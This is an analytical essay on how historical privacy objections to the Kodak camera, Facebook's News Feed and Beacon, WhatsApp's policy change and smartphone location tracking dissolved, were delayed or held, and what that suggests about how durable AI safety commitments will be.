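# How privacy objections fared under adoption pressure, and what that predicts for AI safety norms

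## What does it mean for an objection to erode?

A privacy objection is a public complaint that a product collects, shares or uses personal information in a way it should not. People raised such objections to the hand-held camera in the 1880s and, in this century, to Facebook's News Feed (which gathered friends' activity on one page), phones that record their owners' movements, speakers that listen for a spoken command, and the tracking of web users for advertising. Some objections faded as the product spread, others persisted but companies went ahead anyway, and a few succeeded.

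AI safety norms are expectations about how companies should build, test, release and supervise AI so that it does not cause serious harm. The leading AI companies wrote some of these expectations down as promises, loosened several under competition in early 2026, and partly tightened them again from September. The promises are only a few years old, so there is little direct evidence about how long they last. Privacy objections have a much longer record. What happened to them once it became hard to refuse the product, why did a few survive, and how much of that pattern should we expect to see again in AI safety?

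A norm erodes when it stops constraining behaviour, whether or not people still believe in it. This makes the subject harder than it looks, because people don't always act on their beliefs.

### Norms, laws and promises

Social norms are informal rules that govern behaviour in groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. People can be badly wrong about what others do and think. In one study the encyclopedia cites, all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm can therefore persist after people stop believing in it. Presumably it can also collapse while most people still privately approve of it,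 if each of them thinks the rest have given up on it.

A law is easier to locate than a norm because a legislature passes or repeals it on a known date and courts enforce it, whereas nobody can amend a norm just by deciding to. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces and that the company can rewrite as easily as its own policies. It can help create a norm if rivals start to expect the same of one another.

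### Contextual integrity

Judging whether a product broke a privacy norm requires knowing what the norm was. The most widely used way to find out comes from Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows those norms and violates privacy if it breaks them, even when the information was never secret.

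Nissenbaum's later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes every such norm with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition on which the information passes. When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the condition is confidentiality. If the clinic forwards the same symptoms to an employer, both the recipient and the condition change. Street cameras remove a subtler condition, reciprocity. Although any passer-by can see a person in the street, as defenders of the cameras point out, that person can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the screen.

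Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but a new practice that breaches them can still be justified. She compares the two by who gains and loses, what happens to values such as autonomy, and whether the practice serves the purpose of the setting. Medical secrecy, for example, serves the purpose of medicine because patients who fear leaks lie to their doctors or stay away. The same reasoning can favour passing infection data to health officials against a patient's wishes.

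Contextual integrity judges a practice against people's expectations, which can shift as practices change. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, considers what would happen if judges adopted the theory. He argues that a company that changes its practice in small steps never strays far from what people currently expect, so nobody sues, and each step becomes the benchmark for the next. Rulings would also gradually move the norm in companies' favor, because a company that loses can try again with a variant, while a practice that survives a challenge becomes normal. Nissenbaum had already conceded, in a 2010 book, that the framework seems to offer no buffer against "insidious shifts in practice". Diamantis's argument is a forecast, not a finding from actual rulings, and he allows that rival theories may do worse. A historical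 comparison can avoid the problem by measuring each practice against the norm people held when they first objected, rather than against whatever has become usual since.

### Four outcomes and two tests

We can sort the cases by whether the disputed practice is widespread today and whether the people who objected to it now accept it or only put up with it.

| Outcome | Does the practice run at scale? | What do the objectors make of it? |
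|---|---|---|
| Dissolved | Yes | They accept it |
| Delayed | Yes, perhaps after a pause or a retreat | Many still object and put up with it |
| Partly held | Some of it does; a rule or norm stops the rest | They accept some of it and still reject the rest |
| Held | No, and the objection is a reason why | They still object, or no longer have to |

The question about scale is mostly a matter of counting use of the feature people objected to, not use of the product as a whole. A product can thrive after dropping that feature, and if a product fails because it was expensive or useless, that doesn't show that the objection succeeded.

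Acceptance is harder to establish because people can use something without accepting it. *What is Privacy?* (Hartzog, 2021) describes people with "no practical alternative" to clicking the "I Agree" button, and such a click is weak evidence of acceptance. People may also have stopped noticing the practice or concluded that they cannot control it. Those who still mind may act on their objection once acting becomes easy, while those who have stopped minding will not. "Delayed" therefore covers every practice that went ahead while people still objected, even if the delay was very short.

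Political scientists who study norms between states use a similar pair of measures. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann define a norm's robustness as its "validity", meaning that people accept it in what they say, and its "facticity", meaning that it guides what they do (cited in Dal Mastio and Panizza 2026, *Norms*). The field disagrees about how often norms disappear. Panke and Petersohn studied six security cases and identified conditions under which norms do, including strong challengers and an imprecise norm. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, call claims of norm death empirically incorrect. Although states differ from phone users, this dispute is a reason to ask for good evidence before concluding that an objection has dissolved.

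### The Kodak

Before 1888, having a portrait made meant sitting still in a studio. The law professor Ryan Calo told Smithsonian magazine that sitters had to consent and "cooperate a lot". George Eastman's first Kodak, released that year, came loaded with film for 100 pictures. The owner pressed a button and later posted the whole camera back to the factory. By 1896, according to HistoryNet (2010), the company was making 400 miles of film and photographic paper a month, and in 1900 it brought out the one-dollar Brownie. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* puts sales at 1.2 million cameras by 1905 and adds that nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography. That share looks too high, because in a country of about 84 million it would mean more than twenty photographers for every Kodak, but the sales figure is enough to show that photography was widespread.

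People complained about Kodaks at once. One beach resort posted a notice forbidding them, and the Washington Monument banned them for a time, according to a PBS history quoted in Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004). The *Hawaiian Gazette* of 9 December 1890 called the amateur photographer "merciless and omnipresent", in a clipping that Weinstein shared with a privacy mailing list in *The Kodak Fiend*.

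Six days after that clipping, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, gave the complaint a legal form in *The Right to Privacy* (1890). They started from a gap in contract law. In an English case of 1888, *Pollard v. Photographic Co.*, a court had stopped a photographer from selling copies of a customer's portrait because the sale broke an implied term of their contract. During the argument, the judge asked about a negative taken "on the sly", and the customer's lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to rely on. The hand-held camera made such photographs common at the beach. Warren and Brandeis concluded that protection had to come from tort law, which gives people claims against strangers with whom they have no agreement. In Nissenbaum's terms, the subject and the type of information were the same as in the studio, but the condition of consent was gone.

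"The Right to Privacy" proposed damages for injured feelings, even where the victim had lost no money, and injunctions in a small class of cases. It also let newspapers keep publishing matters of public interest, and ended the right once a person published the facts or agreed to their publication. It mainly opposed publication, especially by the gossip press, while the people who put up notices on beaches objected to the taking of the picture itself. The decisive fight was over another grievance, the use of strangers' faces to sell goods.

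Abigail Roberson, a teenager in New York State, found her portrait on advertisements for Franklin Mills flour, about 25,000 of which had gone up around her home town. She sued, and in 1902 the state's highest court ruled against her, holding that the common law contained no right to privacy. After a public outcry, the legislature in 1903 made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's "name, portrait or picture" for advertising or trade without written consent. *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law* reprints the 1903 wording, and the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy* page has the current text, which also covers likeness and voice. Soon after the 1903 law, Georgia's supreme court recognised a similar claim, and courts in nearly every other state followed.

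Apart from *Pollard*, judges had given little help, and in Roberson the New York court flatly rejected the core claim that Warren and Brandeis had made. The ruling nevertheless led to a statute protecting privacy. This fits poorly with *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparative study which finds that norms between states tend to weaken when challengers deny their core claim and to survive when the dispute is only over how they apply.

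Judged by the two tests, the objection to the camera partly held. Strangers photograph one another constantly, and hardly anyone now wants to forbid it, so that part of the objection dissolved. Parker himself discovered this while seeking the Democratic nomination for president. He told the Associated Press that he reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without fear of being photographed, and Roberson replied publicly that he had no such right. The objection to publication largely dissolved too in New York, where the statute covers only advertising and trade. But the ban on using a stranger's face to sell flour held, and has widened.

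The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reads the episode differently. *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) describes a recurring pattern in which advocates exaggerate a danger, the press spreads the alarm, and people then come to value the product and move on. ITIF (2016) applies this to the Kodak, observing that most people now carry phones in their pockets and "do not give it a second thought". This account fits the beach notices well, though nobody persuaded the objectors of 1890, who died and left the question to people brought up with cameras. It does not fit the flour case, because New York passed its law fifteen years after the Kodak came out and has since extended it.

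### What makes refusal costly

The part of the objection that held was also easy to accommodate. Kodak sold cameras to amateurs who wanted pictures of their families, so a rule about advertisements cost it nothing. The rule affected advertisers such as millers and whiskey sellers, who could ask a willing person to sign a form. A rule against photographing strangers would have restricted how people used Kodak's cameras.

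Adoption pressure is whatever makes people worse off for refusing a product, and it has three sources. The simplest is usefulness, which sold the Kodak. The second is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The Kodak had little of this, since it worked well for the only owner in town, but a person who leaves a social network loses access to the people on it. The third is competition. Newspapers that told readers to "beware the Kodak" also bought unposed pictures of famous people, paying twice as much for them as for studio portraits. An editor who declined on principle would have left the pictures to a competitor.

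The editor faced a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if none did. Norms can solve such problems when people punish violators. A chokepoint can also solve them. This is a single actor, such as a regulator or the maker of a phone's operating system, whose decision binds everyone else. The legislature was the chokepoint for New York's advertisers in 1903. Software added a less noticeable tool, the default setting, which lets whoever chooses it decide for every user who never changes it.

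### Who does the objecting

Privacy objectors are mostly users. They bear the harm themselves and can individually refuse the product, though they lose something by doing so. Warren and Brandeis were unusual among objectors in having a legal theory from the start.

In AI safety, much of the resistance to moving fast comes from inside the industry. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Some have also made pause commitments, which are promises to stop training or releasing models if those safeguards are not ready. Staff, outside researchers and governments also put pressure on them, but the developers made these promises themselves and lose customers by keeping them.

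Acceptance is harder to judge in AI developers than in users. Researchers can ask users whether they have come to like a practice or merely endure it. A developer that weakens a safety promise may have decided that the danger is smaller than it thought, or it may think the danger is just as large but have given in to pressure from competitors. The company has an obvious interest in giving the first explanation, so its own account cannot settle the matter without evidence from its staff, its test results and how it behaves when competitors hold back.

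## Why did protests against Facebook fade?

In September 2006 Facebook was a two-year-old social network with about 9.5 million members, most of them students. To find out what a friend was up to, a member had to open that friend's profile page and look for changes. Early on Tuesday 5 September, the company added News Feed to everyone's home page. It was a running list of what a member's friends had just done on the site, such as joining a group, writing on somebody's page or changing a relationship status. A companion feature, Mini-Feed, listed each member's own actions on their profile, with the times.

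None of this information was new. In *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies*, a favourable article on the technology site TechCrunch, Arrington (2006) wrote that "No one can see anything that they couldn't see yesterday." Four of Nissenbaum's five parameters were unchanged: the sender, the recipient, the subject and the type of information. The fifth, the condition under which information is shared, had changed because friends no longer had to go looking for it.

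The researcher danah boyd argues in *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (2008) that users were disturbed mainly by a sense of exposure and invasion, since their data had always been accessible with some effort. According to The Nation's *About Facebook*, she compared the experience to yelling over the music in a bar and then finding that the music has stopped and everyone is staring.

### The News Feed revolt

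On the Tuesday morning, Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, created the Facebook group Students Against Facebook News Feed on a whim. By that evening it had nearly 100,000 members. Teller's report in Harvard's student newspaper, *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent*, cites a Time magazine count of 284,000 on the Wednesday. InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes* gave 587,715 soon afterwards, and Teller found more than 744,000 within a week of the launch. The last three counts were 3%, 6% and just under 8% of Facebook's 9.5 million members.

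Later accounts give larger figures. Chris Cox, one of News Feed's developers, recalled ten years later that the team woke up to a protest group of more than a million people (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*). The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) reports "millions" of people in the protest groups, on a network of 10 million. The counts made at the time are more believable, and they rule out a million on the first morning.

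Even 8% is easy to misread, because joining a group took one click and News Feed itself publicized the protest. Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Facebook Feeds* points out that whenever a student joined Parr's group, the feed announced it to that student's friends, with a link for joining too. Andrew Bosworth, another of the developers, later took this as proof that the product worked. When Parr's group had 587,715 members, a group calling for a one-day boycott of the site had 4,856, or about one Facebook member in 2,000. Ruchi Sanghvi, also on the team, remembered about a tenth of users threatening to leave or boycott, but people who made that threat by joining a group did not necessarily close their accounts.

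Within a day, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, replied with a post headed "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." He correctly pointed out that Facebook had taken away no privacy options, but this did not calm the protesters. By that Friday he was writing "We really messed this one up", and the company had added a page of controls. Members could now stop the feeds from reporting certain actions, such as commenting on a photo, adding a friend or removing a relationship status, and could remove the times from their Mini-Feed, according to Facebook (2006). Facebook kept the feed itself. InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* (2006) noted that everything also remained on the profile pages, where a nosy friend could still find it. In effect, the controls restored the old arrangement, in which friends had to visit a profile to see what was there, but only for members who changed their settings.

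The organisers told reporters that the controls met most of their complaints, and a 17-year-old who had planned a demonstration outside the company's Palo Alto office called it off, according to International Business Times. This had taken four days, which is too soon for hundreds of thousands of people to have discovered that they liked the feed after all, so the concession, not the product's usefulness, must have ended the organised protest.

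There is reasonable evidence that users came to like News Feed later. Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed* reports that members of the original team said in 2016 that overall activity on the site had doubled. By December 2007, News Feed was one of Facebook's most popular features, according to Kirkpatrick's (2007) Fortune column, *About Face(book)*. Chris Kelly, then the company's chief privacy officer, told The Nation that students on campuses said they had once "hated" the feed and now "can't live without it".

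Most of these witnesses worked for Facebook. Heavier use is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who ignore the feed miss things their friends expect them to have seen. Arrington predicted in the first week that people who opted out would lose their friends' attention and opt back in. Still, the original objection had almost disappeared from public argument by the end of 2007, and nobody seems to have campaigned to bring back the old home page. "Dissolved" is therefore the right label for the objection, at least as it applied to the feed the protesters knew.

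The protests faded partly because new members soon far outnumbered the protesters. Facebook had 57 million active members by December 2007, so at least five out of six had joined since the revolt and had never used the site without the feed. Even if all of Parr's 744,000 protesters had stayed and still hated the feed, they would have made up only 1.3% of the membership. It took a generation for people brought up with cameras to replace the Kodak's critics, but the same change took fifteen months on Facebook.

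### Beacon

In September 2007 Facebook began listing members' profiles on search engines such as Google, where people outside the site could find them. The Nation wrote that the potential loss of privacy was far greater than in the News Feed affair, yet there had been no backlash. Members who did not search for themselves would hardly have noticed the listings, but they could not miss the change Facebook tried two months later.

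Beacon, which Facebook launched on 6 November 2007, reported what people did on other companies' websites. The US chief justice described how it worked in *Marek v. Lane* (Roberts, 2013), his statement on the lawsuit that followed. When someone bought a product or posted a comment on a participating site, the site sent Facebook the action and the person's identity, even if that person had no Facebook account. If they had one, Facebook published the action on their profile and broadcast it to all their friends, unless they clicked an icon in a pop-up window that stayed on the screen for about ten seconds. When one man bought his wife a diamond ring from the online shop Overstock, Beacon notified her of the purchase.

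On 20 November 2007 the campaign group MoveOn started a Facebook group and petition against Beacon, Facebook's advertising system. The petition had 50,000 signatures in nine days, and the group had 68,000 members by 5 December, or 0.12% of Facebook's membership at the time. The News Feed protest had drawn a share about 65 times as large, yet the smaller protest won larger concessions. On 29 November Facebook made Beacon opt-in, so that nothing went out without the member's explicit approval. On 5 December Zuckerberg apologised in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) and let members turn Beacon off entirely. Nineteen people sued in August 2008, and in September 2009 Facebook agreed to shut Beacon down as part of a $9.5 million settlement (Sarno, 2009, *Facebook retires once-embarrassing Beacon advertising system*).

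The 68,000 people who protested against Beacon achieved what the 744,000 who protested against the feed had not, and two differences help explain why. First, the feed showed things friends could always have seen, such as a new relationship status, but Beacon showed them things they had never had access to, such as video rentals. Because Beacon changed who received the information as well as the conditions under which it was shared, Facebook could no longer defend itself by saying "we didn't take away any privacy options". Second, members who disliked appearing in the feed could still enjoy reading it, but probably few people wanted to know what their acquaintances had bought at Overstock, and most of Beacon's benefit went to advertisers.

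Advertisers could also leave more easily than members could. Overstock pulled out on 21 November after about three dozen complaints, and Coca-Cola and the clothing shop Bluefly said they would wait and see, according to *Facebook Lets Users Turn Off Beacon* (Boulton, 2007). Overstock had plenty of competitors, and three dozen complaints were enough to make it withdraw, whereas half a million complaints the year before had not made Facebook drop the feature people objected to. MoveOn had also asked for two specific changes, an opt-in default and a way to refuse the whole programme in one click, so it was obvious whether Facebook had given in.

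With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The order of events does rule out the lawsuit as the first limit on Beacon. The opt-in rule had been in force for almost two years when the lawsuit ended the system, and presumably few people were volunteering their purchases for it to broadcast.

The victory was also narrower than it looks. Roberts noted that nothing in the settlement stopped Facebook from starting the same programme again under another name, and the plaintiffs' lawyer had admitted this in court. About $3 million went to the lawyers and the named plaintiffs, and the remaining $6.5 million went to a new privacy foundation with a Facebook representative on its three-member board. The other people whose purchases Beacon had exposed received nothing. The public dispute had been about what friends could see. As The Nation complained,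 there was little discussion of whether Facebook should know what people do on other websites at all, and the company later broke a promise about that kind of tracking. The objection to Beacon therefore partly succeeded, because the broadcasts stopped but the data collection behind them continued in other forms.

### What users hid, and what Facebook reopened

If the protests faded because people simply stopped minding, we would expect people to become more open over time. *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) provides data to check this. It followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network, mostly undergraduates who had joined by 2005. Seven times between November 2005 and May 2011, the researchers viewed the same profiles from an account that belonged to the network but had no friends in it, and recorded which of twelve profile items were visible.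 The account showed them what a stranger at the same university would see.

The table gives the share of the panel that showed each of six of the items to strangers. The last column marks the items that Facebook converted into links to public pages in 2010.

| Item on the profile | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Converted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% | No |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% | No |
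| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% | No |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% | Yes |
| Home town | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% | Yes |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% | Yes |

Until 2009, almost every profile item became less visible to the public with each snapshot. The News Feed protest was over and the feed was popular, but the same sort of people who had protested in 2006 were closing their profiles to strangers.

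Then, between October 2009 and November 2010, several items rose sharply again. Facebook made two changes in that time. In December 2009 it introduced a new privacy tool, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that the tool did not disclose that it would override some of users' existing choices. In April 2010 Facebook turned entries such as home town, school and favourite bands into links to pages about those things, which were public by default. The screen for converting entries offered "Link All", "Ask Me Later" and, in smaller type, an option to choose pages one by one, but it had no button to refuse.

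The table shows why Stutzman and colleagues attribute the rise to these changes rather than to users caring less about privacy. The items that rose were the ones Facebook had converted. Birth dates and political views, which it had not converted, continued to disappear from the same people's profiles that year. People who had become more relaxed about strangers would be unlikely to share their home town more but their birthday less. By May 2011, most of the reopened items had still not fallen back to their 2009 levels.

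The public reaction to the 2010 changes was loud, and US senators wrote to the company. But *What backlash?* (Hempel, 2010) reports that Facebook gained a net 10 million active users in the weeks after it announced its new features on 21 April, and that a spokesperson said people were deactivating accounts at about the usual rate. Hempel thought that most people did not value privacy very much once they had control over who saw what. The panel suggests that this control was unreliable, since its members had been exercising it for years and Facebook had undone part of their work.

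The long decline before 2009 has other possible explanations. The panel members were getting older, and people looking for a job have reasons to hide their profiles that they lacked when younger. The audience of strangers was also growing, as the researchers counted about 6,400 profiles in the network in 2005 and 22,000 in 2011. The researchers couldn't tell a hidden entry from a deleted one, though surveys from the period show more people choosing stricter settings. Early joiners at one technical university are also not typical of Facebook's users. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to Facebook's users in general, but none makes it more likely that the panel members had stopped caring who could see their profiles.

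The third finding of Stutzman and colleagues was that members very probably told their friends more even as they showed strangers less. The researchers had no panel data on this and relied on other evidence. The number of things a profile could hold had more than tripled by 2012, friends could now tag one another in photos and places, and Facebook itself said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. Whatever members told their friends, they also told Facebook, and often the companies whose apps ran on it. By one estimate, apps had asked for users' birthdays 138 million times, so software companies were collecting in bulk an item that most of the panel had hidden from classmates.

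This may not mean that people were indifferent to privacy from companies, since many did not know what apps took. Stutzman and colleagues also suggest that detailed controls over which friends see what may draw people's attention away from the firm that runs the site. They cite experiments in which people revealed more when they felt in control, but they don't claim to have shown that this happened on Facebook. A cautious reading is that users defended the boundary they could see, and we can infer rather little from their behaviour about whether they accepted what companies did with their data.

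### Two occasions to leave

Hiding a birthday is cheap. Leaving is the stronger test of an objection, and two later scandals gave people a reason to do it.

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. An online campaign urged people to delete their accounts. When Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in late May and early June, 54% of Facebook users said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the past twelve months, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. These figures are weak evidence of an exodus, because most of the twelve months came before the scandal, Pew's question could not distinguish anger about Cambridge Analytica from boredom, and people who delete the app can still log in through a browser.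 MarTech's *Survey* reported that most users in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the end of April said they were staying.

Facebook's users mostly kept their accounts and did less with them. In April 2018, 188.6 million Americans used Facebook on their phones, 7% more than a year before, according to comScore figures in TechRadar's *What scandal?*. But likes, shares and posts fell by almost 20% between April 2018 and the middle of 2019, according to Mixpanel, an analytics firm cited in Hern (2019), *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*. Facebook replied that use was growing by other measures. The comScore and Mixpanel figures can both be right, because comScore counted people and Mixpanel counted what they did. It is unclear how much of the decline was due to the scandal, since activity could have fallen for many reasons over more than a year.

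WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, is a cleaner test because rival apps do nearly the same job for free. In January 2021 it told users they would have to accept a new privacy policy that let it share some of their data with Facebook. Within a week, downloads of the rival app Signal rose from 285,000 to 17.8 million, and Telegram's doubled to 15.7 million, according to DW. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the change (Vanian, 2021, *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals*), moving the deadline for accepting the policy from 8 February to 15 May.

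The rush to WhatsApp's rivals was short. Chan (2021) reports in *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* that Signal's monthly downloads fell from 50.6 million in January to about 7 million in February and 2.8 million in April. April's figure was still twice that of April 2020, so the protest did leave Signal somewhat larger. Telegram's downloads had fallen to slightly below their level a year earlier. WhatsApp's downloads fell by 43% over the four months, but it still had more than either rival.

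Downloads of rival apps were a better measure of curiosity than of how many people left WhatsApp, because people could install Signal and keep WhatsApp. A new messaging app is also useless until one's friends have it. In India, WhatsApp's largest market with 400 million users, research firms saw rivals pass it in the download charts but found no mass uninstalling, according to TechCentral. The objectors ended up with two apps and still had most of their conversations on WhatsApp.

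WhatsApp has since grown to more than 3 billion monthly users, according to a 2025 announcement by Meta, Facebook's parent company. In June of that year, Meta said it would put advertisements in the app's Updates tab. In December it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on its services, except in the European Union and Britain. Personal messages remain encrypted, so Meta cannot read them. WhatsApp's policy change belongs under "delayed" because the protest postponed it by about three months.

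### Lock-in, usefulness and the default

Lock-in from network effects seems to explain why so few objectors left Facebook, and why they instead complained on the site itself, hid things, posted less and added a second app. Kirkpatrick argued during the Beacon affair that members would not "flee lightly", because it takes a lot of work to build a useful network of friends. Economists have since run experiments on whether many people stay on social media only because everyone else does. But lock-in can't explain why News Feed survived and Beacon didn't. Facebook was six times as large when it gave up the Beacon default as when it stood by the feed, so leaving was, if anything, harder for its members.

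Usefulness explains less about why the protests faded than people often assume. It accounts well for News Feed, where people who had objected came to want the feature. It doesn't account for the public home towns of 2010 or WhatsApp's data sharing, because those changes offered users little benefit to discover through use. ITIF's panic cycle, in which people learn to value the product and move on, fits News Feed fairly well but the other two cases poorly.

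Each of these protests won a concession quickly, within four days for News Feed, about three weeks for Beacon and less than two weeks for WhatsApp. Hempel described the company's method as releasing a feature, listening, and dialling it back while users "get used to it". A concession's effect depended on whether it changed the default. The News Feed controls left the feed running for everyone who did nothing, and in 2007 about four in five members kept the default privacy settings, according to The Nation. The Beacon concession reversed the default for everybody, including the 99.9% who had not joined the petition.

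## How did phones and smart speakers become acceptable?

Smartphones and smart speakers gather information while their owners do nothing, whereas Facebook's members typed in much of what the site held about them. A smartphone works out its position from satellites, Wi-Fi hotspots and mobile phone masts. A smart speaker, a loudspeaker that responds to spoken commands, keeps its microphones on all day so that it can detect its name. People complained about both devices early on and bought both in large numbers anyway, but some of the complaints were much more successful than others.

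### The file on the iPhone

On 20 April 2011 the researchers Alasdair Allan and Pete Warden announced that iPhones and some iPads were recording their locations in a hidden, unencrypted file. They called this "clearly intentional", according to *Location Privacy* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. Backups copied the file to owners' computers, and from there it passed onto their next phones. MacRumors' *Researchers Disclose iPhone and iPad Location-Tracking Privacy Issues* (2011) reported that the file had already played a key role in police examinations of phones, so investigators were using it before most owners knew it existed.

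A week later Apple (2011) replied that it was "not tracking the location of your iPhone". It said the file listed hotspots and masts around the phone, some of them more than a hundred miles away. The phone used the list to find its position in seconds, when satellites alone could take minutes. But a year's list of nearby hotspots also roughly records where the phone has been. Apple thought a phone needed no more than seven days of data, and blamed a bug for the year's worth. It blamed another bug for the list continuing to update after the owner had switched location off. It promised to fix both within weeks, to keep the file out of backups, and to encrypt it in the next major release.

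The critics got most of what they wanted because they objected to a secret, lasting record, which Apple could drop without losing anything. Maps and local search still needed the phone's position, and for these Apple pointed to its existing rule that each app had to ask the owner before using location.

### Permission lists that few people read

Android, Google's rival system, requested permission at a different moment, just before the user installed an app. It listed what the app would be able to access, such as the phone's location or text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether these lists warned users. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. The next month they watched 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area find and install apps on their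 own phones. These volunteers thought the interview was about how they chose apps, so they had no special reason to be careful.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. The share was almost the same in the interviews, where 4 of 24 people looked at the list, 10 knew about such lists but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed them.

The survey also asked each person what three permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 people got all three right. That figure understates what they knew, because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half the answers contained something correct. But the interviewees did no better than guessing when asked whether a particular app on their own phone could send text messages. People also overstated their caution. In the survey, 57% said they had at some point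 refused an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of 25 interviewees could give details of having done so.

Three of the ten interviewees who knew about the lists but didn't look at them said they used to read them. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped because so many did. This is habituation, in which people react less to something the more they see it. It is a problem for any system that relies on asking, including AI agents that seek approval before they act. A few interviews can't show how common this was, but Android showed warnings for about 90% of apps, so people had many chances to become habituated. Installing an app, like clicking "I Agree", was weak evidence of acceptance.

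One possible remedy was to let people grant or refuse each permission separately. Felt and colleagues advised against this until people understood permissions better, because they thought it would add complexity without adding control. They also objected to listing permissions at installation, since people dismissed the list and couldn't tell from it which feature needed which permission. Google had chosen that timing because people tend to press OK when a prompt interrupts a task.

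### Asking at the moment of use

In 2015, Android began asking for permission during use, as iPhones already did. A bigger change came in September 2019, when iOS 13 let iPhone owners share their location with an app always, only while the app was open, or just once. As 9to5Mac's *iOS 13 privacy focus has seen background location tracking fall 68%* explains, the phone also reminded owners from time to time that an app was using their location in the background, and offered to turn that access off.

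The effect was large. Location Sciences, a firm that checks location data for advertisers, found that location data collected in the background fell by 68%, while data from apps in use fell by 24%, according to International Business Times. In Digiday's *Apple's new privacy features have further rattled the location-based ad market*, the head of Teemo, whose software collects location data through apps, said the share of people agreeing to background collection was often below 50%. Three years earlier, he said, it had been close to 100%, when people weren't aware they had a choice.

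After the iOS 13 reminders appeared, 80% of the users whom Location Sciences examined stopped background tracking on their phones altogether. The near-100% figure in 2016 did not mean that people had accepted constant tracking. They had objected all along, and this became visible when they could act on it with one tap. These are the advertising industry's own figures, from samples that outsiders cannot inspect, and another executive told Digiday that he had seen no change in the data on sale. Still, Google (2020) reported a similar preference on Android, where over half of users picked "While app is in use" once they had the option. Google then made background access harder to grant. In Android 11, an app requesting it had to send the user to the phone's settings page, according to 9to5Google.

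The middle option also made people more willing to share. Airship's *Apple WWDC 2019 Recap* (2019), which draws on the marketing company's data from 700 million app users, reports that iPhone owners chose "Don't Allow" 17.9% less often than a year earlier once they could pick "while using". On Android, which did not yet have that choice, refusals rose by 36.2%. Airship sells services to app makers, so its figures should be read with some caution, but they are plausible. Someone ordering a taxi can see why the app needs their location and benefits within minutes, while any harm from sharing the data is uncertain, comes much later and may never be traceable to that choice.

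People came to accept sharing their location with an app they were using. But the objection to background tracking partly held, because Apple and Google could set one rule for every app on their phones. Apple later added a similar prompt for ad tracking.

### How location data still reached the police

A location prompt covers only the transfer from the phone to the app. The app's owner may then pass the data to advertising companies, which may sell it to brokers, who sell it to whoever pays. In Nissenbaum's terms, the user approves one recipient, but others receive the data under conditions the user never sees.

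The US border agency bought data from the online advertising system and used it to track phones, according to an internal government document described in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* (Cox, 2026). Such data often comes from ordinary apps, such as video games, dating services and fitness trackers. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, bought tools that can follow phones across whole neighbourhoods, and about 70 lawmakers asked for an investigation. The same month, the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The intelligence agencies published their first report on such purchases in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should make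 law enforcement agencies disclose theirs too.

Phone companies can tell roughly where a phone is without a permission prompt, because they must know this to connect it. AT&T and Verizon sold access to this information, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to back the communications regulator's attempt to fine them, Techdirt reported.

The courts have been stricter about data that police demand than about data they buy. A geofence warrant requires a company to tell police which phones were in a given area during a given period. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020 (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres during a one-hour window. Google returned data on 19 users, and police narrowed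 these down to three, including Okello Chatrie, whom they arrested.

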